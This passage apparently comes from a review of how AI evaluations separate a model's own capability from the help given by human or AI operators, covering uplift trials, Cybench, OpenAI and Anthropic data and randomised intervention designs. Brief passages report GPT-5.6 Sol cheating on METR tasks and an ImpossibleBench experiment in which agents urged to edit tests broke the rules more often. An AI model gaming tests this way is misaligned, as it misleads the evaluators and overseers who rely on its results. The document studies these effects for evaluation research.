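METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who had returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers these figures very weak evidence of how much.

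The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had made this worse by cutting the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

Holding tasks back from a trial can hide a real benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts two of them to half an hour each but makes no difference to the rest. AI saves three hours out of 20, or 15%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

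The tasks that developers did submit show some evidence of this pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The reanalysis can't include the tasks that developers withheld, where the speedup may have been larger still.

AI agents also made working time harder to measure. A developer can start three agents on three tasks and finish all three within an hour. If the developer records an hour for each task, and each would have taken an hour by hand, the trial shows no benefit even though the developer did three times as much work in that hour.

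METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this trial method "now unreliable". METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, which might persuade more people to follow the rules. It is also considering trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to take part, and METR would need more people to get equally precise results.

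The laboratory trial seems to have avoided most of this. In each group, 64 people attended at least 35 sessions, and only four people in the control group reported using AI to study. The participants were beginners doing unfamiliar work, so they had no established way of doing it with AI. Refusals are likely to be most common where people already rely on the tools, which is also where researchers most want to measure the tools' economic value.

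### Trials fall behind the models

Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026. Two new models came out during the trial, and the researchers gave participants access to them partway through. A smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), appeared in December 2025 and tested ChatGPT o1, which was about a year old by then. An automated test can give a result for a new model within weeks, while the largest uplift trials published in 2026 tested models from 2025.

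Newer evidence is more limited. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomised study in which five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 research papers, with and without an AI agent. People working with the agent finished faster and recovered better when they got stuck. However, all five were coauthors of the study and knew when they were using the agent, and the study had no independent check on whether they had reproduced the results correctly.

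Other researchers have tried to estimate uplift without a trial. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before, he estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. METR's 2025 trial gives a reason for caution, because developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, even though they took longer to finish.

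Vaccaro and colleagues accept that trials can't keep up with every release. They suggest using past trials to fit a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores:

U ≈ β1 × BM1 + β2 × BM2 + … + βn × BMn

Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the weight that best fits earlier trials. Evaluators would calculate the predicted uplift for each new model and run a trial only as an occasional check or when the prediction crossed a threshold.

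This would be quick, but there are few trials to fit the formula to. Vaccaro and colleagues found nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, which used different tasks and scoring methods, and several didn't report the uplift ratio. A formula with many weights could match so few results almost perfectly and still predict badly. Hong and colleagues chose the models in their laboratory trial for their results on biology benchmarks, and the trial showed that strong benchmark scores don't guarantee much practical help. The formula might still work for new versions of a model that people use in the same way as before. But an agent that does the work itself would change how people use AI, and the old trials would then be a poor guide.

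### The user's skill

A trial that finds no uplift may have tested people who couldn't use the model well. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, and some participants hardly used the models. Those who used them more weren't significantly more successful at cell culture. Hong and colleagues suggest that good results may take more skill in prompting than participants learned in a four-hour course. They also point out that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. An expert using the same models might do much better, so they caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

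*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on biology tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four sets of tasks that allowed the comparison. But the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that users weren't getting the models' best contributions.

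The contrast with the laboratory trial is probably due more to the tasks than to the users, who were beginners in both studies. A model can answer a written question but can't carry out a laboratory procedure. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Vaccaro and colleagues' third condition, testing the model alone, is also impossible for laboratory work unless the model can control the equipment.

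A skilled user can lower the uplift as well as raise it. Imagine a task that depends on one piece of knowledge, which 10% of novices and 90% of experts already have. Anyone with the knowledge succeeds half the time, and anyone without it fails. If the model supplies the knowledge to everybody, it has very different effects on the two groups:

novices: 5% rises to 50%, U = 10

experts: 45% rises to 50%, U ≈ 1.1

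The model gives the same information in both cases. METR's developers were in a similar position to these experts. They gained nothing from AI on projects they knew well, but in preliminary tests, agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of the required code without help. The uplift result alone would not have shown this ability.

Uplift can also vary between trials of the same model. Vaccaro and colleagues list two trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on similar tasks in planning how to acquire biological weapons. The one reported with the model's release found an uplift of 2.1, and a later one found 1.5, which wasn't statistically significant. Chance, different participants or different scoring could all explain the gap.

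Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want evaluators to specify in advance how much training users receive and what software they have, and to vary these conditions where possible. This would help evaluators tell whether poor results come from a weak model or an unprepared user. Anyone later assessing a particular threat could then use the results from the users who most resemble the attackers. But every extra condition requires more people. A trial of novices, trained users and experts, each with and without the model, would have six groups. With about 200 people per group, it would need about 1,200 participants, including about 400 experts.

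## How assisted and unassisted results compare

To measure how much an operator changes a model's score, an evaluator needs the reverse of an uplift trial, in which the same model attempts the same tasks with the same budget, with and without a person. Two studies from 2024 came fairly close to this. By 2026 there was much more evidence about models working with people, but most of it came from AI companies' daily work, where nobody has the model repeat a task alone for comparison.

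### Hints for olympiad problems

*Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2024) is the source *AI Agents That Matter* cites for the jump in GPT-4's score from 0% to over 86%. Its benchmark has 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, and a model has to write a program that passes hidden tests. GPT-4 solved 8.7% on its first try. The best automated method, which let GPT-4 revise its code and look up similar problems with their solutions, raised this to 20.2%.

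The researchers then picked 15 problems that neither GPT-4 nor the older GPT-3.5 had solved with any method. A tutor with access to the solutions read each draft and commented on its mistakes. The tutor could make general remarks, such as that the algorithm was wrong, but could not suggest specific fixes. With this help, GPT-4 solved 13 of the 15 problems and GPT-3.5 solved none.

The models and problems were the same with and without help, but the limits on attempts and drafts differed. With a tutor, GPT-4 had three attempts at each problem and up to five drafts per attempt. The automated runs counted a single attempt, with at most three rounds of revision. Choosing problems the model had failed without help also favoured the tutored runs, since a model that fails a problem through bad luck may well solve it next time.

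Luck and extra attempts can't explain most of the gain, though. To solve 13 of 15 problems within three attempts each, without benefiting from the hints, GPT-4 would have needed a solve rate p of about 49%:

1 − (1 − p)^3 = 13/15, so p ≈ 0.49

At that rate, it would have failed a given problem with all eight automated methods less than 1% of the time.

Some of the hints gave away much of the solution. On one problem, the tutor asked whether GPT-4 could use the order of the cows to calculate the number of steps directly, which led it to replace a slow simulation with a simple count. On another, GPT-4 kept calculating a position from the wrong starting point until the tutor told it the right one, a hint that is hard to distinguish from a specific fix.

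GPT-3.5 couldn't use hints like these, so the hints weren't complete solutions. The experiment found a real difference between two models that had both scored zero. Shi and colleagues write that one model may be a single correction away from a solution while another misunderstands the whole problem. But the result may not extend to hard problems, because 13 of the 15 problems came from the contest's easiest level.

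### Subtasks in Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of help that was the same for every model. The benchmark has 40 professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, each with a series of questions leading up to the flag. In unguided runs, the agent had only the exercise. In guided runs, it answered the questions in order, and the last one asked for the flag.

One exercise has a login page that requires a one-time password. The questions are which file contains the login details, which file contains the weakness, what faulty operator that file uses, and what kind of value gets past the check. The third question includes the answer to the second, because it names the file with the weakness. GPT-4o got only the second question wrong and found the flag.

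The table shows how many of the 40 exercises each model solved with one attempt per exercise.

| Model | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 |

Guidance made little difference overall. The eight models together succeeded in 31 of 320 attempts without the questions and 35 with them, and three of the models did slightly worse with guidance. A difference of one exercise can easily be chance. Guided agents also had fewer actions for finding the flag. They could take five per question, which left only five for that step, while unguided agents could take 15 in total. Some guided models may have missed an exercise because of this.

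The effect of guidance was more consistent when Zhang and colleagues kept the best of three attempts, which they did for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with four scaffolds each. Guidance raised the score in six of the eight combinations of model and scaffold and lowered it in none. The total rose from 51 to 64 out of 320.

Guidance also helped models solve harder exercises. Without it, no model solved an exercise that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. With guidance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken 2 hours and 3 minutes. The hardest exercise took the fastest team almost 25 hours, and no model solved it even with guidance on the right kind of attack.

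These gains are far smaller than GPT-4's with a tutor, partly because Cybench's totals include exercises that the agents could already solve. A fairer comparison counts only the exercises a model had failed. GPT-4o failed 35 in its single unguided attempts and solved seven in total with guidance, so guidance helped it solve at most 20% of those it had failed, compared with 87% for GPT-4 in the tutoring experiment. Some of this gap may arise because a tutor can respond to the mistake a model has just made, whereas Cybench's list of questions is fixed, but the two sets of tasks were also very different.

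### Research tasks at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, a goal it had set the previous autumn. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had met the goal by its own metrics. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, so the milestone is an assisted result.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some data on how often people stepped in during real tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents between January and July. OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a person, used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose over the period, but over half of the successful tasks in the four- to eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that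 agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

An intervention may not have been necessary, since the researcher may have only stated a preference or corrected something the agent would have noticed by itself. Suppose that agents succeeded on 60% of these tasks and that 55% of the successes involved an intervention. The agents would then have completed 27% of all the tasks without help. Their success rate working alone would be between 27%, if every intervention was essential, and 60%, if none was.

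Comparing the success rates of assisted and unassisted tasks wouldn't show whether help improves performance, because people step in when an agent is struggling. For example, agents working alone might complete 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and help might raise the rate on hard tasks to 50%. If researchers help with every hard task and no easy ones, the success rate will be 50% for assisted tasks and 90% for unassisted ones. Help would appear to lower the success rate, even though it more than doubles the rate on hard tasks.

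Naam, who also criticised automatically scored tests, reads OpenAI's chart as showing an unassisted 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes. This means that agents working alone complete four out of five tasks that take a person 15 minutes. On the curve METR uses, the 80% horizon is related to the 50% horizon h by:

t80 = h × 0.25^(1/β)

If β is between 0.7 and 1, Naam's figure corresponds to a 50% time horizon of one to two hours. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it evaluated in June 2026, is 11.3 hours.

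Both figures are meant to measure agents working without an operator, so the gap between them doesn't show how much an operator helps. It probably has more to do with the tasks, since METR's are self-contained and OpenAI's come from ordinary research. OpenAI's data also covers agents from earlier in the year. Any unassisted figure from data like OpenAI's is likely to be too low, because a task the agent would have finished alone can't be counted as an unassisted success if someone stepped in.

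Even when agents completed a task without an intervention, they depended on decisions people had already made. OpenAI's researchers chose which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what the agents wrote. An agent that also had to choose its own tasks might get quite different results.

### Work that Claude leads at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which measures how its staff and its models divide the work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL3, a model does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls leading the work, a model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

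Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic says Claude is "not operating fully autonomously" in any of the work the company measured, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

The 26% figure is a share of work, so it can't be compared with a solve rate. It would rise if staff became more willing to delegate, even if Claude were no more capable. Supervision could range from reading the final result to correcting the model every hour. Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

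METR investigated how much AI assistance speeds up Anthropic's progress. It worked with the company's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and published its report on November 5. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which mainly assists human researchers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts AI's share at about 80%, a figure METR considers very uncertain.

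These figures allow a rough estimate of what people and models achieve together. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast:

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

The true effect may be larger, because Anthropic's staff already used some AI in the earlier period.

The staff themselves reported far greater gains. In informal polls, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People had given them with little thought, and a faster researcher doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI made 45% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go only 1.7 times as fast:

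1 / (0.55 + 0.45/12) ≈ 1.7

People can also misjudge their own speed, as METR's trial with experienced developers showed. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, listed in its *Featured Research*, the median worker reported that AI had raised the value of their work 1.4 to 2 times. METR sees reasons to doubt this estimate.

Outsiders can't check most of the assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment also compared two periods at one company. METR had no runs in which Claude attempted the same research without people, so it can't tell how much of the joint result Claude could have produced alone.

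### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on AI research with very little help. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public, then asked the papers' authors to grade the work as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed. Each agent ran Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for computing.

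The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in OpenClaw. Of the researchers' colleagues who answered the question, 9 of 11 had expected the agents to get caught in a loop of errors.

But the papers were poor. The original authors scored them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

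The study had no second group of agents steered by a researcher, so it can't show whether more help would have fixed the papers' problems. Several smaller kinds of help didn't. After some trial runs, the team told the agents to explore for longer, but the agents still committed too early. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the original authors later criticised, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The team also gave each agent an extra day, but the scaffold's built-in reviewer rated the paper on tables a weak reject both before and after the extension.

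GPT-4 had used criticism well in the olympiad experiment, where the tutor knew the solution and could focus on the mistake that mattered. The AI reviewers mixed serious faults with many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. A person who told the agents which criticism to act on might have made a large difference.

Comparing the agents' papers with the originals isn't fair, because the original authors had spent much longer on the work, had used far more computing, and knew they were grading an AI system. A weak scaffold is a less likely explanation for the rejections, because another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own scaffold had similar failings. The type of task seems to matter more. In CRUX #1, an agent with an older model published its app after five interventions, most of them trivial.

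### Judging the result afterwards

People can also change the score of an unassisted run after it ends. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks, and METR's estimate of its 50% time horizon depended on how cheating was counted: 11.3 hours if it counted as failure, 71 hours under an intermediate treatment, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider these figures robust.

A small example shows how a few decisions can have such a large effect. Suppose that an agent attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. With β at 0.7, METR's curve gives these horizons:

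| Treatment of the three cheating runs | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 9 hours |
| Leave them out | 57% | 24 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | 54 hours |

The highest estimate is six times the lowest, although nobody helped the agent and only three runs are in dispute.

METR has also compared automatic tests with human review of the same code. In a 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from METR's developer trial. Its code passed the tests on 38% of them, but reviewers considered none of it ready to add to the project without changes. In 2026, METR asked the maintainers of several projects to review agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks. It estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Human contributors can normally revise their code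 after such a review, but the agents had no chance to.

Grading assisted runs more strictly than unassisted ones can hide the operator's effect. Suppose that help raises an agent's success rate from 30% to 60% on automatic tests, and that human reviewers reject half of the solutions that pass. If the evaluator uses automatic tests for the unassisted runs and human review for the assisted ones, both scores are 30%. A fair comparison needs the same grading as well as the same model, tasks and budget.

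### How few comparisons are matched

| Comparison | Model | Tasks | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Same | Same 15, chosen because the models had failed them | More attempts and drafts with the tutor |
| Zhang and colleagues (Cybench) | Same | Same 40 | 15 actions per exercise unguided, 5 per question guided |
| OpenAI | Several over seven months | Different, and people chose when to step in | Not controlled |
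| Anthropic's index | Several over six months | Different | Not controlled |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Several over more than two years | Same index of benchmark scores, but no unassisted research to compare | Grew over time |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Same in both main runs | Two, with no version that had an expert's help | Same in both main runs |

Only the two studies from 2024 tested the same models on the same tasks with and without help, and neither kept the budget equal between the two conditions. In both, help raised the overall score, by about 1 percentage point in Cybench's single attempts and by 87 points in the tutoring experiment. This wide range reflects the kind of help and the choice of tasks more than what an operator usually adds. The models are also old, and newer agents correct many of their own mistakes, so a simple hint may now add less on short tasks. But on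 a task that lasts days, one correction at the right moment could keep most of the run from being wasted.

An evaluator could measure this by deciding at random, before each run, whether an operator may step in. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 50% would take about 90 runs in each group, by the formula for uplift trials:

7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04 ≈ 90

Kirgis and colleagues allowed each agent $3,000 for model use. With that budget, 180 runs could cost up to $540,000, not counting other computing or the operators' pay.

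If all the work takes place inside a virtual machine, the evaluator may be able to compare assisted and unassisted results with fewer resources by copying the machine when the agent gets stuck. One copy would continue with a hint and the other without, each with the same remaining budget. The two copies would share everything that had happened so far, which removes one source of chance differences. The copy without the hint should receive a neutral message, such as a request to carry on, because any interruption might lead an agent to reconsider its approach.

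## Whether a result belongs to the model or to the operator

An intervention log doesn't show what the agent would have done without help. Some useful help also doesn't appear in the conversation, because the operator provides it by choosing or restarting rather than giving advice.

### How an operator's knowledge enters a run

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and an agent has to find and fix the fault. The operator knows that the shop's program causes the double charges by resending a payment when the payment service responds slowly, without checking whether the first payment went through.

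The most obvious way for an operator to leak the solution is to state it in a hint. If the operator tells the agent to check for an earlier payment before sending another, the agent only has to write a few lines of code. A question can give away nearly as much. Only someone who had already diagnosed the fault would think to ask "What happens when the payment service is slow?", so the question points the agent to the fault even though it sounds neutral.

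An operator can also rule out dead ends without contributing an idea. Say the agent lists four possible causes, one of which is right, and can investigate only two. If it picks at random, it will investigate the right one half the time. If the operator first rules out two of the wrong ones, the agent will investigate the right one every time, so the operator has doubled its chance of success.

A warning may depend on hindsight. An operator who saw an earlier run fail because the agent upgraded the payment library might advise the next agent to leave the library alone. That advice comes from a failure the new agent never saw, even though it looks like ordinary caution. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) addresses a related problem in training a monitor for coding agents. The monitor learns when to redirect an agent or pause it to ask a person, partly from recorded runs whose outcomes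 are known. Each recording contains only the continuation that happened, so the paper treats its training labels as judgements made with hindsight, not as measurements of what an intervention would have changed.

An operator can raise a score without sending the agent any message, by choosing when to stop or restart a run. Suppose half of all runs begin in the right file and 60% of those succeed, while runs that begin elsewhere always fail. The agent's solve rate is 30%. An operator who restarts every run that begins in the wrong file will raise it to 60%, and the final transcript will look like an unassisted success. The evaluator can detect this only by keeping the abandoned runs.

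Knowledge can also come from people who aren't operating the agent. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) described a finding that Claude agents had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an expert at the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work. If any of that research reached the agents, even a complete record of what Anthropic's scientists told them wouldn't show it. High-level direction can also matter a lot, because telling an agent which data to search may rule out most dead ends.

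### Replaying the run

The most direct check is to copy the agent's environment from just before an intervention, as described earlier, and let the agent continue without the help. This requires several copies, because an agent can behave differently from the same starting point. If the agent fixes the double charges without the hint in seven of ten copies, it probably didn't need the hint. If it doesn't fix them in any copy, the hint probably contributed much to the original result.

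Replay works best for a single intervention. If the operator explains the fault and later adds, "Now do the same for refunds," the later message makes no sense without the explanation. The evaluator then has to remove both and can measure only their combined effect.

### Several operators, and operators who don't know the answer

Another check is to have several people assist the same agent on the same tasks. If the agent succeeds 75% of the time with one operator and 40% with two others, the operator clearly matters. Similar success rates are harder to interpret, because all three operators may be supplying the same knowledge.

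Operators also have to decide when to step in. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) had three people independently mark where an agent should pause, reconsider or clarify something, using a recording of Claude taking 56 actions to fix a bug in astropy, an astronomy library. The researchers used only a second round of labels, and they mention this to show how hard the labeling task is to specify. Claude struggled in the middle of the run but eventually fixed the bug by itself. An operator who had stepped in during the struggle could easily have taken credit for a fix that Claude would have made anyway.

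With enough people and tasks, evaluators can estimate each operator's contribution statistically. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, explains each answer by the difficulty of the question and the ability of whoever answers it. In its simplest form:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a study in which Riedl and Weidmann used this approach to estimate the AI's ability, a person's ability when working alone, and a person's ability when working with the AI. The two human abilities were statistically distinct. People who were better at understanding what others think did better with AI but not alone. So evaluators can't assume that two operators with the same expertise will give an agent equally useful help.

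Evaluators can also withhold the solution from the operator. The tutor in the olympiad experiment had the solutions, so the gain combined the effect of knowing the answers with the effect of having an attentive reader. To separate these effects, an evaluator could randomly choose which of several equally qualified operators see the solution. Suppose the agent fixes 20% of faults alone, 30% with an operator who doesn't know the answer and 60% with one who does. The operator's attention and general skill would account for 10 percentage points of the gain, and knowing the answer for another 30.

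A blind operator may still contribute a lot. An experienced programmer might find the cause of the double charges in ten minutes and then give the same hint as someone who knew the cause from the start. Operators also stop being blind once they have watched a few runs of the same task, so each operator should see a task only once.

### Randomising help at one decision

A randomised experiment measures the effect of help without anyone having to judge whether a particular hint mattered. Suppose the agent investigates the double charges and proposes its first change to the code. The software then tosses a coin to decide whether an operator comments on the proposal or the agent gets a neutral message to carry on. After 200 runs, the results are:

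| At the first proposed change | Runs | Faults fixed | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's comment | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| Neutral message | 100 | 36 | 36% |

effect of the comment = 54% − 36% = 18 percentage points

With this many runs, the 95% interval is about 4 to 32 points. If the true effect is 18 points, about 36 of the 54 assisted successes would be expected without the comment.

The 18 points are a net effect. The comment might have rescued 24 runs and ruined 6, in which case 24 of the 54 successes depended on it. We can't tell from the experiment which runs those were. If an operator has nothing useful to say when the coin flip assigns a comment, the run must still count in the assisted group. Moving it would make the groups different, because operators may stay silent mostly when the agent is already doing well.

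### Randomising help at every decision

Operators usually have many chances to step in. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomised help at every eligible decision within a run. Health researchers use the same design, called a micro-randomised trial, to test repeated interventions. The evaluator specifies in advance which decisions are eligible, such as every time the agent proposes to use a tool. At each one, the software records the proposal and everything that has happened so far, then assigns help or no help with a known probability, which was always one half in these experiments.

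The quantity they estimate is the effect of help at one decision on the final outcome:

b(h; π) = E[Y_t(1; π) − Y_t(0; π) | H_t = h]

Here h is the recorded history up to decision t, and Y is the final outcome, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The 1 and 0 in brackets mean help and no help at decision t, and π is the rule that determines help at all later decisions. The formula gives the average effect of help at decision t on the final outcome, among runs with the same history, if later help follows π.

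The rule for later help matters because early help changes what happens next. Suppose the repair of the double charges has two decisions at which an operator might point to the faulty code:

| Help at the first decision | Help at the second decision | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30% |
| No | Yes | 50% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 60% |

Help at the first decision alone adds 30 percentage points and help at the second alone adds 20, but help at both adds only 30, so the separate effects can't be added together. Early help therefore adds only 10 points if the operator would have helped at the second decision anyway. If a coin toss determines the later help, early help adds 20 points on average.

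Early help can also change how many more coin tosses there are to decide whether the agent gets help. An agent that goes straight to the faulty code may finish before the second toss, while one that struggles takes more actions, goes through more tosses and collects more help. An analyst who compared runs with a lot of help to runs with little could therefore conclude that help was harmful, even though every toss was fair.

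Sawarni and colleagues estimate three effects that differ in what happens at the other decisions:

- the effect of help now, with later help still assigned at random;
- the effect of help now, with no help afterwards;
- the gain from always helping at one type of decision, compared with never helping at all.

Only the effect with random later help can be estimated without further assumptions about how help works. In simplified form:

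effect = average of [A × Y / e − (1 − A) × Y / (1 − e)]

A is 1 if the agent got help at that decision and 0 otherwise, and e is the probability of help. The researchers also predict each outcome from the run's history, which makes the estimate more precise. Poor predictions don't bias the estimate, because the probability of help is known.

The effect with no later help is harder to measure because few runs provide direct evidence. If ten more decisions follow, only one run in 1,024 will happen to have no help at any of them. The researchers use a statistical model to estimate how much the later help changed each outcome, then subtract it. The result is right only if the statistical model correctly describes how the effect of help depends on the history. Estimating the gain from a whole policy of helping requires the same kind of statistical model. Of the three effects, this gain is the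 closest to the difference between an assisted and an unassisted result.

### What the randomised experiments found

The operator in two of the three experiments was another model, GPT-6 Luna. It reviewed actions proposed by two smaller models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5.

One experiment used τ-bench Retail, a simulated shop in which agents look up orders, make changes and talk to customers. Each agent attempted 228 tasks ten times. Each time an agent proposed a tool call, a coin toss determined whether the call went ahead directly or a reviewer saw it first. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer.

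Review raised GPT-5 nano's success rate for calls that looked up information and calls that changed records. The evidence was clear for cancelling orders and changing items but not for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, review had almost no effect on lookups overall but helped with account details.

The researchers also checked their model of policy gains against new runs. With GPT-5 nano, they ran nine policies 456 times each, with each policy reviewing only one type of call. The estimated gain was positive for all nine policies in both the model's predictions and the new runs. For eight of them, the gain in the new runs fell within the model's 95% interval.

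In ToolSandbox, agents carried out tasks on a simulated phone. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls to time and calculation tools raised its score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). Reviewing its calls to one of these tools, which converts a date into a timestamp, raised the score by 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6), so review may have helped little with most of the calls in the group. But Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 overlapping groups without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Even if review had no effect, two or three of 49 such intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance. The researchers recommend using these results to choose what to test in a separate trial.

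The remaining experiment found that the effect of harmful advice depended on when the agent received it. Qwen3.5 Flash had up to six tries at programming problems from ImpossibleBench, some of which had contradictory tests. After each of the first five failures, it randomly received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The harmful note raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and by 9.4 after the fifth. It had almost no effect when the agent's code passed fewer than half of the tests, but raised the rate by 5.7 points when the code passed at least 80%.

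This design would be harder to apply to human operators, who get tired and learn from earlier runs. A model can review thousands of proposals and start each run with no memory of the last. People also notice problems at moments nobody listed in advance, such as when an agent contradicts itself. Sawarni and colleagues consider detecting such moments and including them in the randomisation an open problem. Their agents were also relatively small models, so the effects may differ in size for the strongest models.

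### When the operator lowers the result

An operator can also make a model look less capable than it is. In the double-charge example, the agent might propose the right fix, but the operator might reject it because they think the bug is in the database.

In the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone looked for this kind of loss across 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The researchers expressed 370 results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a value of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

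| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, on tasks with a choice between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, on tasks with open-ended content to create | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, when people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
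| The better of the two, when AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The clearest exception was tasks on which people were better than the AI, where the combination did better than either. Creative tasks were another possible exception. The combination did significantly better on them than on decision tasks, but its average gain could have been due to chance.

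In one set of experiments, people working with AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The experiments didn't test this explanation directly.

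For an evaluator, the relevant comparison is between the AI working with a person and the AI alone. When the AI was stronger than the person, adding the person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation. However, in over 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after the AI gave its input. The result therefore applies most directly to operators who approve or choose among a model's proposals, and much less to someone who restarts a server.

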